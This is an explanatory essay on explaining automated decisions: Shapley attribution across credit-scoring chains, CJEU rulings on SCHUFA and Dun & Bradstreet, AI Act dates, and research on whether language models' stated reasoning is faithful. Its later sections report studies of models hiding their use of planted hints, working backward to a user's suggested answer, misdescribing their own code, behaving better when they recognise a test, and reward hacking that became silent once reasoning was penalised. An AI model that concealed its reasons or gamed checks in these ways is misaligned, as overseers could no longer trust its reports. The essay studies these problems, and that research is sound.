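The zero rule can hide information an applicant would want. Suppose the missed payment lowered the score by 90 points but a very long credit history raised it by 90, leaving it equal to the reference applicant's 680. The score then contributes nothing to the difference between the two people, so the bureau has no contribution to divide. The applicant doesn't learn about the missed payment, even though the score would have been 770 without it. Averaging over many reference applicants helps, since few of them will have exactly the applicant's score.

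### The explanation depends on where the stages are cut

A more basic difficulty shows up in a chain with three yes-or-no inputs:

- x₁ is 1 if the applicant has no missed payments.
- x₂ is 1 if the applicant has a long credit history.
- x₃ is 1 if the applicant has a steady income.

The bureau computes the score s = x₁·x₂, and the bank computes the decision y = s·x₃. The bank therefore approves the loan (y = 1) only if all three inputs are 1. All three inputs are 0 for the reference applicant and 1 for the real applicant.

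For the whole chain, the decision is x₁·x₂·x₃, which stays at 0 until the last of the three values is swapped in and then changes to 1. There are six possible orders, and each input comes last in two of them, so each gets a share of 1/3.

The stage-by-stage calculation starts with the bank's model, which has two inputs, the score s and x₃. Whichever comes last gets all the credit, so each gets 1/2. The bureau's two inputs, x₁ and x₂, also matter only together, so they split the score's 1/2 and get 1/4 each.

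| Who computes what | No missed payments (x₁) | Long history (x₂) | Steady income (x₃) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company computes everything | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| The bureau combines x₁ and x₂, the bank adds x₃ | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| The bureau combines x₂ and x₃, the bank adds x₁ | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

All three arrangements approve exactly the same people, but income seems to matter twice as much as missed payments in the second row and half as much in the third. If the bank bought the bureau and merged the two models, every customer's explanation could change even if every decision stayed the same. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee "implementation invariance", the property that two models with identical outputs get identical explanations.

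The second row arguably answers a different question, because it first divides the credit between the score and the bank's own data, and then divides the score's part. That could be useful to the two companies, but an applicant who reads "income: 50%" will probably take it as a statement about income. The usual checks wouldn't settle the matter either. The shares add up to 1 in every row, and the bank refuses the loan if any one of the three inputs is reset to 0, which doesn't support the idea that income counted double. The ambiguity arises because the inputs matter only in combination, and a list of separate shares can't show that. Phrases in a legal text can interact in the same way.

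### Tests on loan data

Chen and colleagues tested the method on a public data set about home equity loans. They divided its 22 inputs among three simulated companies. One model produced a fraud score, another a credit score, and a bank's model combined both scores with the remaining inputs to predict whether the borrower would be a good risk. They judged the prediction against the recorded outcome.

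Explaining only the bank's model showed that the two scores were extremely important, which tells an applicant very little. Propagating the shares showed that the fraud score relied heavily on the age of the applicant's oldest account, and the credit score on the number of months since the last late payment.

That last effect is strange because a low number of months since a late payment counted in the applicant's favour, as if it were better to have paid late recently. This is probably because the data set uses negative codes for special cases, such as −7 for people who have never paid late. If so, the explanation describes the model correctly, but an applicant who took it literally would draw the wrong conclusion.

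To check the shares, the team took 1,000 applicants, replaced the five inputs with the largest shares and measured how much the model's output changed. G-DeepSHAP did about as well as the best alternatives, KernelSHAP and IME, and was several orders of magnitude faster. Those two methods estimate Shapley values for the whole chain by running it many times on altered data. G-DeepSHAP did much better than LIME, which fits a simple model to the chain's behaviour around one applicant. Most importantly for lending, the alternatives require access to every model in the chain.

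A second test used a chain of two models that recognises handwritten zeros. G-DeepSHAP performed as well as IME and better than KernelSHAP and LIME, and it ran about ten times faster than any of the three.

These results are good evidence that the method finds the inputs that matter, but weaker evidence about the size of each share, which the choice of cut affects. No real companies took part, so the test didn't show whether a bank and a bureau would cooperate.

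Chen and colleagues recommend the method mainly for debugging models and finding leads to investigate. They write that computing exact values or using interpretable models may be more appropriate for high-stakes decisions, which is close to Rudin's advice. But they add that neither is feasible when separate companies own the models. Lending decisions are high-stakes and also split between companies, so the method is a second-best option there.

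### Compared with whom?

The choice of reference applicants also affects the explanation. Chen and colleagues show this with a neural network that predicts from health survey data whether someone will die within 15 years. When they compared a 74-year-old man with the whole survey population, age and sex dominated the explanation. When they compared him with other older men, sex no longer mattered, age mattered less, and physical activity mattered much more. Both explanations are accurate, but the second is more useful to a man who wants to live longer.

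They recommend choosing reference groups by characteristics that people usually can't change, such as age and sex. This seems sensible for health advice but risky for credit. If a bank compared every woman only with other women, sex would get a share of zero, even if the model deducted points from every woman. Someone who suspects sex discrimination needs a comparison with men.

### SCHUFA: when the score is the decision

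Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects. Article 15(1)(h) entitles the affected person to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In a chain of companies, however, it isn't obvious which one makes the decision.

SCHUFA, a German credit bureau, predicts how likely people are to repay by comparing them with groups of similar people whose behaviour it knows. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in court as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. When she asked for her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms. It refused to disclose the inputs and their weights, citing trade secrecy, and said its clients made the actual decisions. The data protection authority of the state of Hesse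 declined to intervene. OQ sued, and a court in Wiesbaden asked the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) whether producing a score can itself be an automated decision.

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually known as the SCHUFA judgment, the CJEU held that the automated calculation of a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The court reasoned that the word "decision" is broad enough to include calculating a probability. The score significantly affected OQ because, according to the Wiesbaden court, banks almost always refused the loan when the score was too low.

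The court also wanted to prevent a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, the bureau wouldn't have to explain its score. The lender might have to explain it but couldn't, because it "generally does not have" the information.

Scoring of this kind is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies. The exceptions cover decisions that are necessary for a contract with the person, that the person has explicitly consented to, or that a national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. According to MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling*, the German court still had to establish whether the score had played a determining role in OQ's case, whether an exception applied, and whether SCHUFA had met the GDPR's conditions.

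The ruling closes the gap only for scores that lenders rely on strongly. A commentary on Verfassungsblog (2023) notes that the CJEU relied on the Wiesbaden court's description of how lenders behave. The same score could be a decision at a bank with a strict cut-off but only an input at a bank that weighs it against twenty other factors. In the second case the gap remains, because the bank must explain the decision but the bureau has the information needed to do so.

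Shapley values are also a poor measure of how strongly a lender draws on a score. In the three-input example, the score's share of the decision is 1/2, yet a score of 0 leads to a refusal every time. The court looked at how often a low score leads to a refusal, and by that measure the bank in the example draws on the score as strongly as possible.

### Dun & Bradstreet Austria: what the company has to explain

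A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found in an automated assessment that she wasn't creditworthy. The agency gave her a score and told her that it had given "equal weighting" to certain socio-demographic data. An Austrian federal court held in 2019 that the agency had not told her enough to understand how it had arrived at the score.

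The information CK received also showed very good credit standing, the opposite of the assessment that led to her being refused the contract. The method the agency had described to her was apparently not the one used for that assessment.

A Vienna court then had to decide what the agency must hand over, and it appointed an expert. The expert said the agency should provide CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value she had received on each factor and the intervals within which different data get the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores produced by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check whether the agency had applied it.

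In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU confirmed that the GDPR contains a genuine right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data. The company must give this explanation in a concise and intelligible form. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets this standard, but a system's complexity doesn't excuse the company from explaining it. The person must be able to understand which of their data the company used. For a case like CK's, the court suggested that it could be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

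In the deposit pipeline, the charity therefore couldn't satisfy the tenant by handing over the rule program's code. The words "actually applied" also rule out a merely plausible explanation. If the discrepancy in CK's case is real, the agency has to explain how it obtained the assessment that led to the refusal.

It is less clear how CK could tell whether the explanation she gets is faithful. The Vienna court had asked whether the information must be detailed enough for her to check this herself. The CJEU replied that she has a separate right to check her personal data, but it didn't give her a right to the material needed to check the explanation.

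If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Leaving this decision to an authority or court is a reasonable compromise if the authorities have the staff and expertise to examine scoring models. National laws can't exclude access to trade secrets across the board, as Austria's did. In March 2025 the Austrian data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade association for financial service providers about the ruling and the right of access in credit scoring.

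### What-if explanations across two companies

Varying the data, as the court suggested, produces explanations whose truth doesn't depend on where one company's model ends and the next begins, an advantage the court didn't mention. Whether a statement such as "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan" is true depends only on the chain's inputs and outputs. In the three-input example, changing any one input to 0 leads to a refusal under all three arrangements.

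Two companies can also explain a decision together without sharing their models. The bank says it would have approved the loan at a score of 620, and the bureau says the score would have been 650 without the missed payment. The applicant can conclude that the bank would have approved the loan if not for the missed payment.

A what-if statement is harder to work out if both companies use the same information. If a change of address affects the score and also enters the bank's model directly, the bank has to run its model with both the new address and the new score. Many different changes may also each have led to approval, and a company could mention the one that is least embarrassing to itself. Still, an applicant can act on a what-if statement, and an authority with access to both models can test it by running them.

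### The AI Act and its dates

The EU's AI Act adds duties for high-risk systems, which include most systems that assess people's creditworthiness. It distinguishes between the provider, who develops a system, and the deployer, who uses it under their own authority. Article 13 requires the provider to supply instructions that cover the system's capabilities and limits and help the deployer interpret its output. Article 86 requires the deployer to give an affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements.

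Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, a guide for deployers, notes that providers don't have to answer requests from affected people, and that Article 86 covers decisions a human makes with the help of a system's output, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR covers only fully automated ones. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide a right to an explanation, so in lending it will probably matter mainly when a loan officer makes the final decision.

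| Duty | Who owes it | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h): explain an automated decision | Whoever makes the decision, which can be the bureau | 25 May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 86: explain the system's role in a decision | The deployer | 2 August 2026, though this is open to dispute |
| AI Act, Article 13: supply instructions for use | The provider | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |

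Article 13 was also due to apply in August 2026. The EU postponed it in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026) because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. The law firm Cuatrecasas explains in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) that the postponement covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, of the Act, and Article 13 is in Section 2.

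Article 86 is in Chapter IX. The amended timetable, reproduced in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, keeps 2 August 2026 as the application date for everything it doesn't list separately. On a literal reading, deployers have therefore owed explanations since August 2026, 16 months before providers have to give them any instructions.

A bank could dispute this reading because Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and most of Article 6, which classifies systems as high-risk, has been postponed. Cuatrecasas also explains that a type of system lawfully on the market before the postponed rules take effect can stay there without additional obligations, as long as its design doesn't change significantly. A bureau that launches a scoring model in 2027 and doesn't change it could therefore avoid the new duties for years. The GDPR has no such exemption,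 so for now the two CJEU judgments give applicants a firmer basis for requests.

### Ranking explanation methods against the Act

The Act doesn't say which explanation method a company should use. Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul (2026) rank ten explainable AI (XAI) methods in *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*. They rated each method from 1 to 5 on properties such as stability, meaning that similar cases get similar explanations. ChatGPT drafted the ratings, and the researchers changed all of them after reviewing them against the research literature. A legal expert on the team determined which properties each article requires. For Article 86, these are faithfulness, robustness (which includes stability and resistance to manipulation) and brevity.

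The table gives the results for four methods, calculated from the paper's ratings and formula. SHAP is the standard way of computing Shapley values for models. Anchors finds a short if-then rule that holds for cases like the applicant's. RuleSHAP uses Shapley values to build a set of rules. DiCE finds small changes to the applicant's data that would have reversed the decision.

| Method | Faithfulness | Robustness | Brevity | Overall |
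|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Anchors | 0.70 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.68 |
| RuleSHAP | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.67 |
| DiCE | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.80 | 0.67 |

SHAP also ranked first for Articles 13 and 14, with a score of 0.84, and for the technical documentation that Article 11 requires, with 0.76. Sovrano and colleagues varied the legal weights by up to 0.2 in either direction, and the order of the methods stayed the same. This tests only the weights, and the ratings are more doubtful because they are expert judgments, not measurements. Sovrano and colleagues also say that a high score does not prove compliance.

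The ranking is also hard to apply to a chain of companies. SHAP's perfect faithfulness rating applies to exact Shapley values, and approximations can be less faithful, according to the paper. A bank that doesn't have the bureau's model can't compute exact values for the whole chain. The list of properties also omits whether an explanation stays the same when the same calculation is divided differently between companies.

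DiCE produces the kind of what-if statement that the CJEU suggested. It loses most of its points on stability, because it starts its search at random and can find different changes each time. This is a weakness if a company presents one suggestion to an applicant as the only one. But each suggestion can still be correct, and the company could reduce the problem by running several searches and reporting what the results have in common.

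### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

The CJEU wants explanations to help people contest decisions, and an explanation can reveal some errors. If the bank says that a missed payment lowered the score by 15 points, an applicant with proof of having paid on time can show that the decision relied on false data. An explanation can also reveal that the model used a factor the law forbids.

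It is much harder to show that a model drew the wrong conclusion from correct data. The bank's model in the home loan test had an AUC of 0.681, which means it would rank a randomly chosen good risk above a randomly chosen bad one about 68% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. Such a model makes many mistakes, and a perfectly faithful explanation of a mistaken refusal would look just like an explanation of a correct one.

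Chen and colleagues also look for mistakes directly, by using Shapley values to divide up the model's error on a case instead of its output. They tested this on a model that predicts deaths from health survey data, after changing some people's weights from kilograms to pounds. Explanations of the model's output barely revealed the problem. Explanations of its errors revealed it among people who had died, because the inflated weights had led the model to predict that they would survive. The problem was hard to see among survivors because it made the model's correct predictions more confident.

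This method requires data on whether applicants repaid, which lenders have only for the people they lend to. A bank eventually learns which borrowers couldn't repay, but it rarely learns which rejected applicants would have repaid, and those applicants are the ones with a reason to complain.

German law allows lenders to use a credit score only if the data behind it can be shown, using a scientifically recognised statistical method, to be relevant to the prediction. This requirement validates the scoring procedure rather than each individual score, so a bureau can meet it and still be wrong about a particular applicant.

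### The company that owes the explanation may not have the evidence

Under Article 86, a bank that uses a bureau's scoring system would have to explain the system's role in its decision. Even once Article 13 applies, the instructions for use it requires won't give the bank enough information to do this, because they describe how the system works in general and the bank needs to know why this applicant's score was 560.

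It is also unclear whether a bank that buys only the score owes the explanation. The bureau runs the system, so the bank could argue that it isn't the deployer. The bureau could reply that it doesn't make the lending decision. SCHUFA made a similar argument under the GDPR and lost, but the CJEU hasn't yet decided how the AI Act applies to such a case.

A bank could require by contract that the bureau return Shapley shares or what-if answers for each refused applicant, but it would have difficulty checking them. If it sends the bureau 20 points and gets back 15 for a missed payment and 5 for a short history, it can check that these add up to 20, but not whether the correct split was 5 and 15. The discrepancy in CK's case suggests that this is a practical concern. To check the split, someone would have to run the bureau's model on the applicant's data, and apart from the bureau itself, probably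 only an authority or a court could have that done.

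## A language model's stated reasons and its internal computation

A bank can't look inside a credit bureau's model, but the developers of a language model can examine its internal computation and also ask it how it reached an answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at the AI company Anthropic did both with Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from 2024. The model's explanation of how it added two numbers did not match the computation it had used.

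### How the model adds 36 and 59

The model adds 36 and 59 along separate paths at the same time. One path estimates the rough size of the sum by combining "something near 36" with "something near 60" to get "near 92". Another path finds only the last digit, using a memorised table of one-digit sums in which 6 and 9 give a number ending in 5. The model then combines the two results to get 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper on the method, also describes a path of intermediate precision.

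When Lindsey and colleagues asked the model how it got 95, it replied that it had added 6 and 9 to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. They also analysed this longer conversation and found the same paths as before.

The reply is partly true, because the model did look up 6 + 9. It also proves that the sum is 95, so it justifies the answer and will convince most readers. But it isn't faithful, because the model didn't carry a 1. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training text, but it learned to add through a separate process that adjusted its internal connections until its predictions improved. As a result, its explanation of addition wasn't guaranteed to match how it adds.

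### How researchers make an attribution graph

The evidence for the two paths comes from an attribution graph, a diagram of which internal components influenced which others while the model answered one prompt.

A language model contains layers of artificial neurons, along with attention layers that move information from one word to another. Single neurons are hard to interpret because many of them respond to several unrelated things. The researchers therefore train a second network to imitate the neuron layers with a much larger set of units, called features, of which only a few are active at a time. For Claude 3.5 Haiku they used 30 million features, and on average 235 were active for each word or word fragment. Training minimises

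Σ ‖ŷ − y‖² + λS

Here y is the output of a neuron layer, ŷ is its imitation, and the sum runs over all layers. S is a penalty that grows as more features become active, and λ sets its weight. The penalty keeps the number of active features small, and as a result many of them respond to something recognisable, such as numbers that end in 6. People label a feature by reading the texts in which it is active.

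Next, the researchers run the imitation on a single prompt. They add a correction wherever it deviates from the original, and they fix the attention layers to behave exactly as they did in the original. The imitation then produces the same output as the original on that prompt, and the direct influence of one feature on another is a simple product:

influence of s on t = (activity of s) × (strength of the connection from s to t)

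The influences on a feature add up to its total input, so a researcher can start at "95" and trace the computation backwards. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so the researchers discard the unimportant ones. This typically removes nine tenths of the features and other nodes, along with about a fifth of the behaviour the graph explains. They then group similar features by hand.

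### Testing the graph by intervening in the model

The graph describes the imitation, so it is only a hypothesis about the original model. To test it, researchers suppress certain features in the original and check whether the output changes as the graph predicts.

When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for "ends in 6", the model confidently answered 98. The tens digit stayed the same, and the last digit became 8, as in 9 + 9 = 18. By the same logic, suppressing "ends in 9" should have given 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the model answered 91. The experiment is good evidence that the model computes the last digit on a separate path, but weaker evidence that anyone understands how that path behaves when disturbed.

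The feature for 6 + 9 was also active in text that wasn't about arithmetic. In a reference to volume 36 of a journal, it helped the model predict the year 1995, which is 1959 + 36. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the model predicted 1998. These results make it less likely that the path appeared in one graph by chance.

### How much the graphs leave out

No single percentage captures what remains unexplained, but several measurements suggest that it is a lot:

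- Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are the successes, and they write that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.
- In a smaller research model, the imitation without corrections chose the same next word as the original on 50% of test prompts. The test left out prompts on which the original was very confident.
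- For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the imitation's error in reproducing the neuron layers was 21.7%. The corrections make up the difference, but nobody can interpret them.

The graphs also don't show why the attention layers move information from one word and not another. One layer after an intervention, the imitation responds much as the original does, but the discrepancies grow over the following layers.

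Since May 2025, anyone has been able to make such graphs for popular models with downloadable parameters, using the software released with Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025). The housing charity couldn't make them for a closed model rented over the internet, because the method needs access to the model's internals.

### Reasoning that comes before the answer

In the addition example, the model explained its answer after giving it. Many current models first write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought. This text is more likely to be faithful, because the model can use its earlier words when it produces the later ones. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3.5 Haiku's written reasoning with attribution graphs on several tasks.

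| Task | What the model wrote | What the researchers found inside |
|---|---|---|
| 36 + 59, explained afterwards | It carried the 1 | An estimate and a last digit, combined |
| Square root of 0.64 | It worked from the square root of 64 | The same |
| Cosine of 23,423 | It used a calculator | No calculator, and no sign of a calculation |
| Cosine of 23,423, with a final answer of 4 suggested by the user | The cosine is 0.8 | 4 divided by 5 |
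| What to ask a pregnant patient with high blood pressure and abdominal pain | Ask about her vision, because she may have preeclampsia | Features for preeclampsia led to the question |

In the fourth task, the next step multiplied the cosine by 5. The model worked backwards from the user's answer of 4 to find a cosine that would lead to it. The cosine's true value is about 0.755. When the researchers suggested other answers, the model changed its written steps to arrive at those instead. When they made wrong suggestions about the square root, its result didn't change. Someone reading only the text would see a series of forward steps in both cases.

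The medical example shows that stated reasons can also be right. Preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, wasn't in the prompt, but the model's features for it were active. When the researchers suppressed them, the model proposed asking about decreased appetite, which would fit a gallbladder problem. Lindsey and colleagues warn that this simple textbook case doesn't justify relying on the model without a doctor.

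### Planting a hint

Testers who can't look inside a model can add a hint to a question and check whether the model's stated reasoning mentions using it. Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, giving models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a user's opinion about the answer or an answer apparently obtained through unauthorised access. If a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, and a faithful account should mention it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's stated reasoning mentioned the hint in 25% of such cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%.

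*CRoS* (2026), which proposes a training reward intended to make written reasoning more faithful, uses only hints that point to wrong answers and only questions that the model answers correctly without a hint. Suppose a model gets 200 questions right, switches to the hinted wrong answer on 50 of them, and acknowledges the hint's influence on 20 of those 50. Its score is 20/50, or 40%, and the other 150 questions don't count. The questions are open-ended, so the model is unlikely to give the hinted answer by chance.

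Researchers also differ on what counts as a mention. *CRoS* has a second language model judge whether the text acknowledges that the hint influenced the answer. *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), which tests closed models on medical questions, searches for phrases that refer to the hint. If a model writes "the hint suggests B, but I reached B independently", the phrase search would count this as a mention, but a strict judge should not.

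Newer models do better on average. *Lie to Me* (2026) found that models with downloadable parameters acknowledged the hint 69.7% of the time, though the rate ranged from 35.5% to 79.4% depending on the type of hint. These figures come from different models and a different scoring method, so they are only roughly comparable with 25% and 39%. Earlier work reviewed in *Lie to Me* suggests that models may also disclose more in the text they write before answering than in the answer itself. A charity that stores only the final answers could lose the more informative text.

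Anthropic has reported that its recent models no longer use such hints, though others dispute this. If they don't, the test would have few cases to count. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked instead for contradictions on ordinary questions, without planted hints. In the deposit case, a tester could ask "Did the landlord miss the deadline?" and, separately, "Did the landlord meet the deadline?" If the model answers yes both times and argues fluently for each, at least one of the arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. The paper found less of this kind of unfaithfulness in models that reason at length, but still found some.

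*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes tentative tests from November 2026 in which Claude Fable 5.2, one of the strongest public models, was given programming tasks that tempt a model to cheat. The model seemed almost perfectly honest at first, but closer reading showed that its descriptions of its solutions gave numbers that differed from those in the code in ways that mattered. Someone who read only the descriptions would have missed this.

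The model also behaved differently when it was told about the test. In one task, it took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts, but in only 7% when the prompt said the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. An earlier version's rate barely changed, from 57% without that statement to 53% with it. If acknowledging a hint depends on context in the same way, a model's score on a test it can recognise could overstate how candid it is in ordinary use.

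### Google's training accident

Training can make a model's written reasoning less informative even if nobody intends it. Developers often train a model by scoring its work, and the model can learn shortcuts that earn a high score without doing the task properly, which is known as reward hacking. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), Google's October 2026 account of its safety work on its new model, describes a case in which a penalty for shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well.

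Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) on a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning. But signs of reward hacking in its solutions rose by 26%, and the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

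If the 26% rise applies to all shortcuts, every 100 at the start became 126 by the end. Silent shortcuts rose from about 11 to 46, while openly discussed ones fell from about 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the run by counting suspicious words would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, even though it had grown by about a quarter.

In a comparable run in which the scoring no longer took the reasoning into account, the model discussed shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This supports Google's conclusion that the penalty caused the silence. The evidence is only one small run and one comparison, so the effect could be much larger or smaller elsewhere. Google cites the accident as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

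### Is written reasoning an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a model's written reasoning can't be treated as an explanation of how it reached its answer without further evidence. Besides the hint experiments, they point to cases in which a model makes a mistake in its written steps and corrects it without saying so. In the deposit case, the model might write that the landlord sent the list on 12 April and then count 44 days, which is right only for 14 April, so the count can't have come from the written date. They also suggest that such mismatches are to be expected because a language model computes many things in parallel, while a text presents one step after another. The text will therefore usually show at best a selection of the computation. The addition example fits this description well.

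In reply, researchers at METR, which evaluates AI models, argue in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (Von Arx, Deng and colleagues, 2025) that the usual hints are too easy. A model can copy "the answer is B" without writing anything about it. When the researchers used hints that were hard to decode, the models almost always wrote out the decoding steps. A model has a limited number of layers in which to compute each word, so if a task needs more steps than those layers allow, the text is the natural place to put intermediate results. Claude 3.5 Haiku can add 36 and 59 without writing anything down, but it would probably need to write out the steps of a long calculation.

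The reply seems right about monitoring. Someone who wants to know whether a model is planning something complicated and harmful can learn a lot from its reasoning, even if the text omits some influences. But a tenant or loan applicant needs to know what decided their case, and a simple influence can decide it. This problem remains even when the question is hard. Chen, Benton and colleagues found that models mentioned hints less often on the harder of their two question sets, presumably because copying an answer is easy however hard the question is. The reply holds only when it is hard for the model to use the particular information that the reader is worried about.

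What counts as hard also changes as models improve. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (September 2026) relayed press reports that OpenAI's Astra model would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets it reason outside the usual written sequence. A model that can perform more steps this way needs to write fewer of them down.

### A trace made of written reasoning

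Text in a pipeline is better evidence of how a result was produced when the next stage takes that text as input. In the deposit pipeline, the extraction stage passes "list sent 14 April" to the rule program, which receives nothing else about the list. That line therefore determines the verdict, and the trace reliably records what the rule program used. If the extraction stage also writes a paragraph about why it chose 14 April, that paragraph may not describe how it chose the date.

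The first kind of text becomes less reliable if a language model replaces the rule program and can also read the tenant's emails. The model might take the date from the emails and ignore the line it was given. Bu and colleagues found that letting later stages see the original problem helps them recover from earlier mistakes. Giving later stages this access therefore makes the final answer more accurate, but it also makes the trace weaker evidence of where the answer came from.

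The charity can test how much the model depends on its written reasoning. *Lie to Me* describes earlier experiments in which researchers cut a model's reasoning short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it. If the extraction stage still returns 14 April after someone changes the date in its reasoning to 28 March, the model probably didn't depend on that sentence. If it gets just as many dates right with no written reasoning, it didn't need the text for this task, and METR's argument offers little reassurance. The charity could also plant its own hint, such as an email in which a friend of the tenant guesses the wrong date, and check whether the model adopts the guess and, if so, whether its written reasoning discloses that.

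Whatever these tests show, a reviewer can still check the claims in the model's reasoning. If the reasoning quotes an email to support the date 14 April, the reviewer can open the email. If the email contains the quotation and is about the itemised list, it supports the date, whether or not the model relied on it. Asking the model afterwards why it chose the date is much less useful, because it may give a sound argument for the answer, like "I carried the 1" for a sum, that doesn't help the reviewer predict how the model will handle the next tenant's emails.

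## Legal research assistants that retrieve sources and then write

A reviewer who can't see how a language model reached an answer can still open the source it cites. Legal research tools make this easy. A lawyer types in a question, and the tool writes a few paragraphs with links to statutes and court decisions.

Vendors offer the links as protection against invented cases. In 2023, a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief that cited cases ChatGPT had made up. According to Hicks (2026), in *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*, courts worldwide have since issued more than 2,000 decisions involving AI-fabricated material, most of them in cases where people represented themselves. *Commit or Abstain?* (2026) cites a tracker in which 1,264 of 2,203 such matters date from 2026.

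Most of these tools use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). A search engine finds documents that seem relevant, and a language model then writes an answer with those documents in its prompt. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations". A hallucination is, roughly, a false statement that a model presents as fact. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2024) tested such claims and found that whether they hold depends heavily on what counts as a hallucination.

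### From a question to a cited answer

Long before anyone asks a question, the company splits its documents into passages. A neural network turns each passage into a vector, a long list of numbers, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When a lawyer asks a question, the network turns that into a vector too. The search engine then ranks the passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question's vector *q* and a passage's vector *p*:

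similarity(*q*, *p*) = (*q* · *p*) / (‖*q*‖ ‖*p*‖)

The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Many products also search for keywords. The program pastes the best passages and the question into a prompt, and the language model writes the answer. The model can add citations as it writes, or another program can add them afterwards.

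Vendors publish few technical details. The three products that Magesh and colleagues tested showed lawyers which documents the search engine had retrieved, but not exactly which passages the model had received.

| Stage | What the lawyer sees | What the company could show | What nobody can fully follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split the documents | Nothing | Where each passage starts and ends | |
| Turn text into vectors | Nothing | The numbers | Why a passage got those numbers |
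| Rank the passages | A list of documents | Each passage and its score | |
| Assemble the prompt | Nothing | The whole prompt | |
| Write the answer | The answer | Which model wrote it, with what settings | How the model got from the passages to each sentence |
| Attach citations | The links | Whether a link came with the sentence or later | Whether the model relied on the linked passage |

Lawyers can't see much of the process because vendors choose not to show it. Vendors could already display the full prompt, which would let a lawyer check whether the model received the decisive paragraph.

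Every stage can introduce errors, including the splitting of sources into passages. *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* (de Martim, 2026) gives an example from Article 150 of the Brazilian constitution. One item in the article lists "religious entities and temples of any cult", followed by their charities. The words that forbid governments to tax these groups come earlier in the article, so a passage containing only the item would leave out the rule.

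Vectors can also put unrelated texts close together. When Magesh and colleagues asked Lexis+ AI about notable opinions by the fictional Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, it offered *Luther v. Locke*, a real case that a different judge decided. They suspect that the search engine matched the query to this case because the plaintiff is named William Luther and the word "judge" appears nine times in the short text.

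Westlaw's tool repeatedly made statements that rested on overruled cases, without citing those cases. Magesh and colleagues think the tool may add citations in a second pass and leave out any case that Westlaw has flagged as bad law. If so, a safety feature leaves the statements that most need checking without links to their sources.

### Four ways to answer one question

In the journal version of the study, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) score each answer on two properties. An answer is correct if it is "both factually correct and relevant to the query", and incorrect if it "contains any factually inaccurate information". A partial answer without false statements counts as correct. A response is a refusal if the tool declines to answer or gives an irrelevant answer.

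Correct answers then get a second label:

- Grounded: the "key factual propositions" in the answer "make valid references to relevant legal documents".
- Misgrounded: the answer cites sources for these propositions but misinterprets them, or the sources don't apply.
- Ungrounded: the answer cites nothing for them.

An answer is accurate if it is correct and grounded, incomplete if it is a refusal or ungrounded, and hallucinated if it is incorrect or misgrounded.

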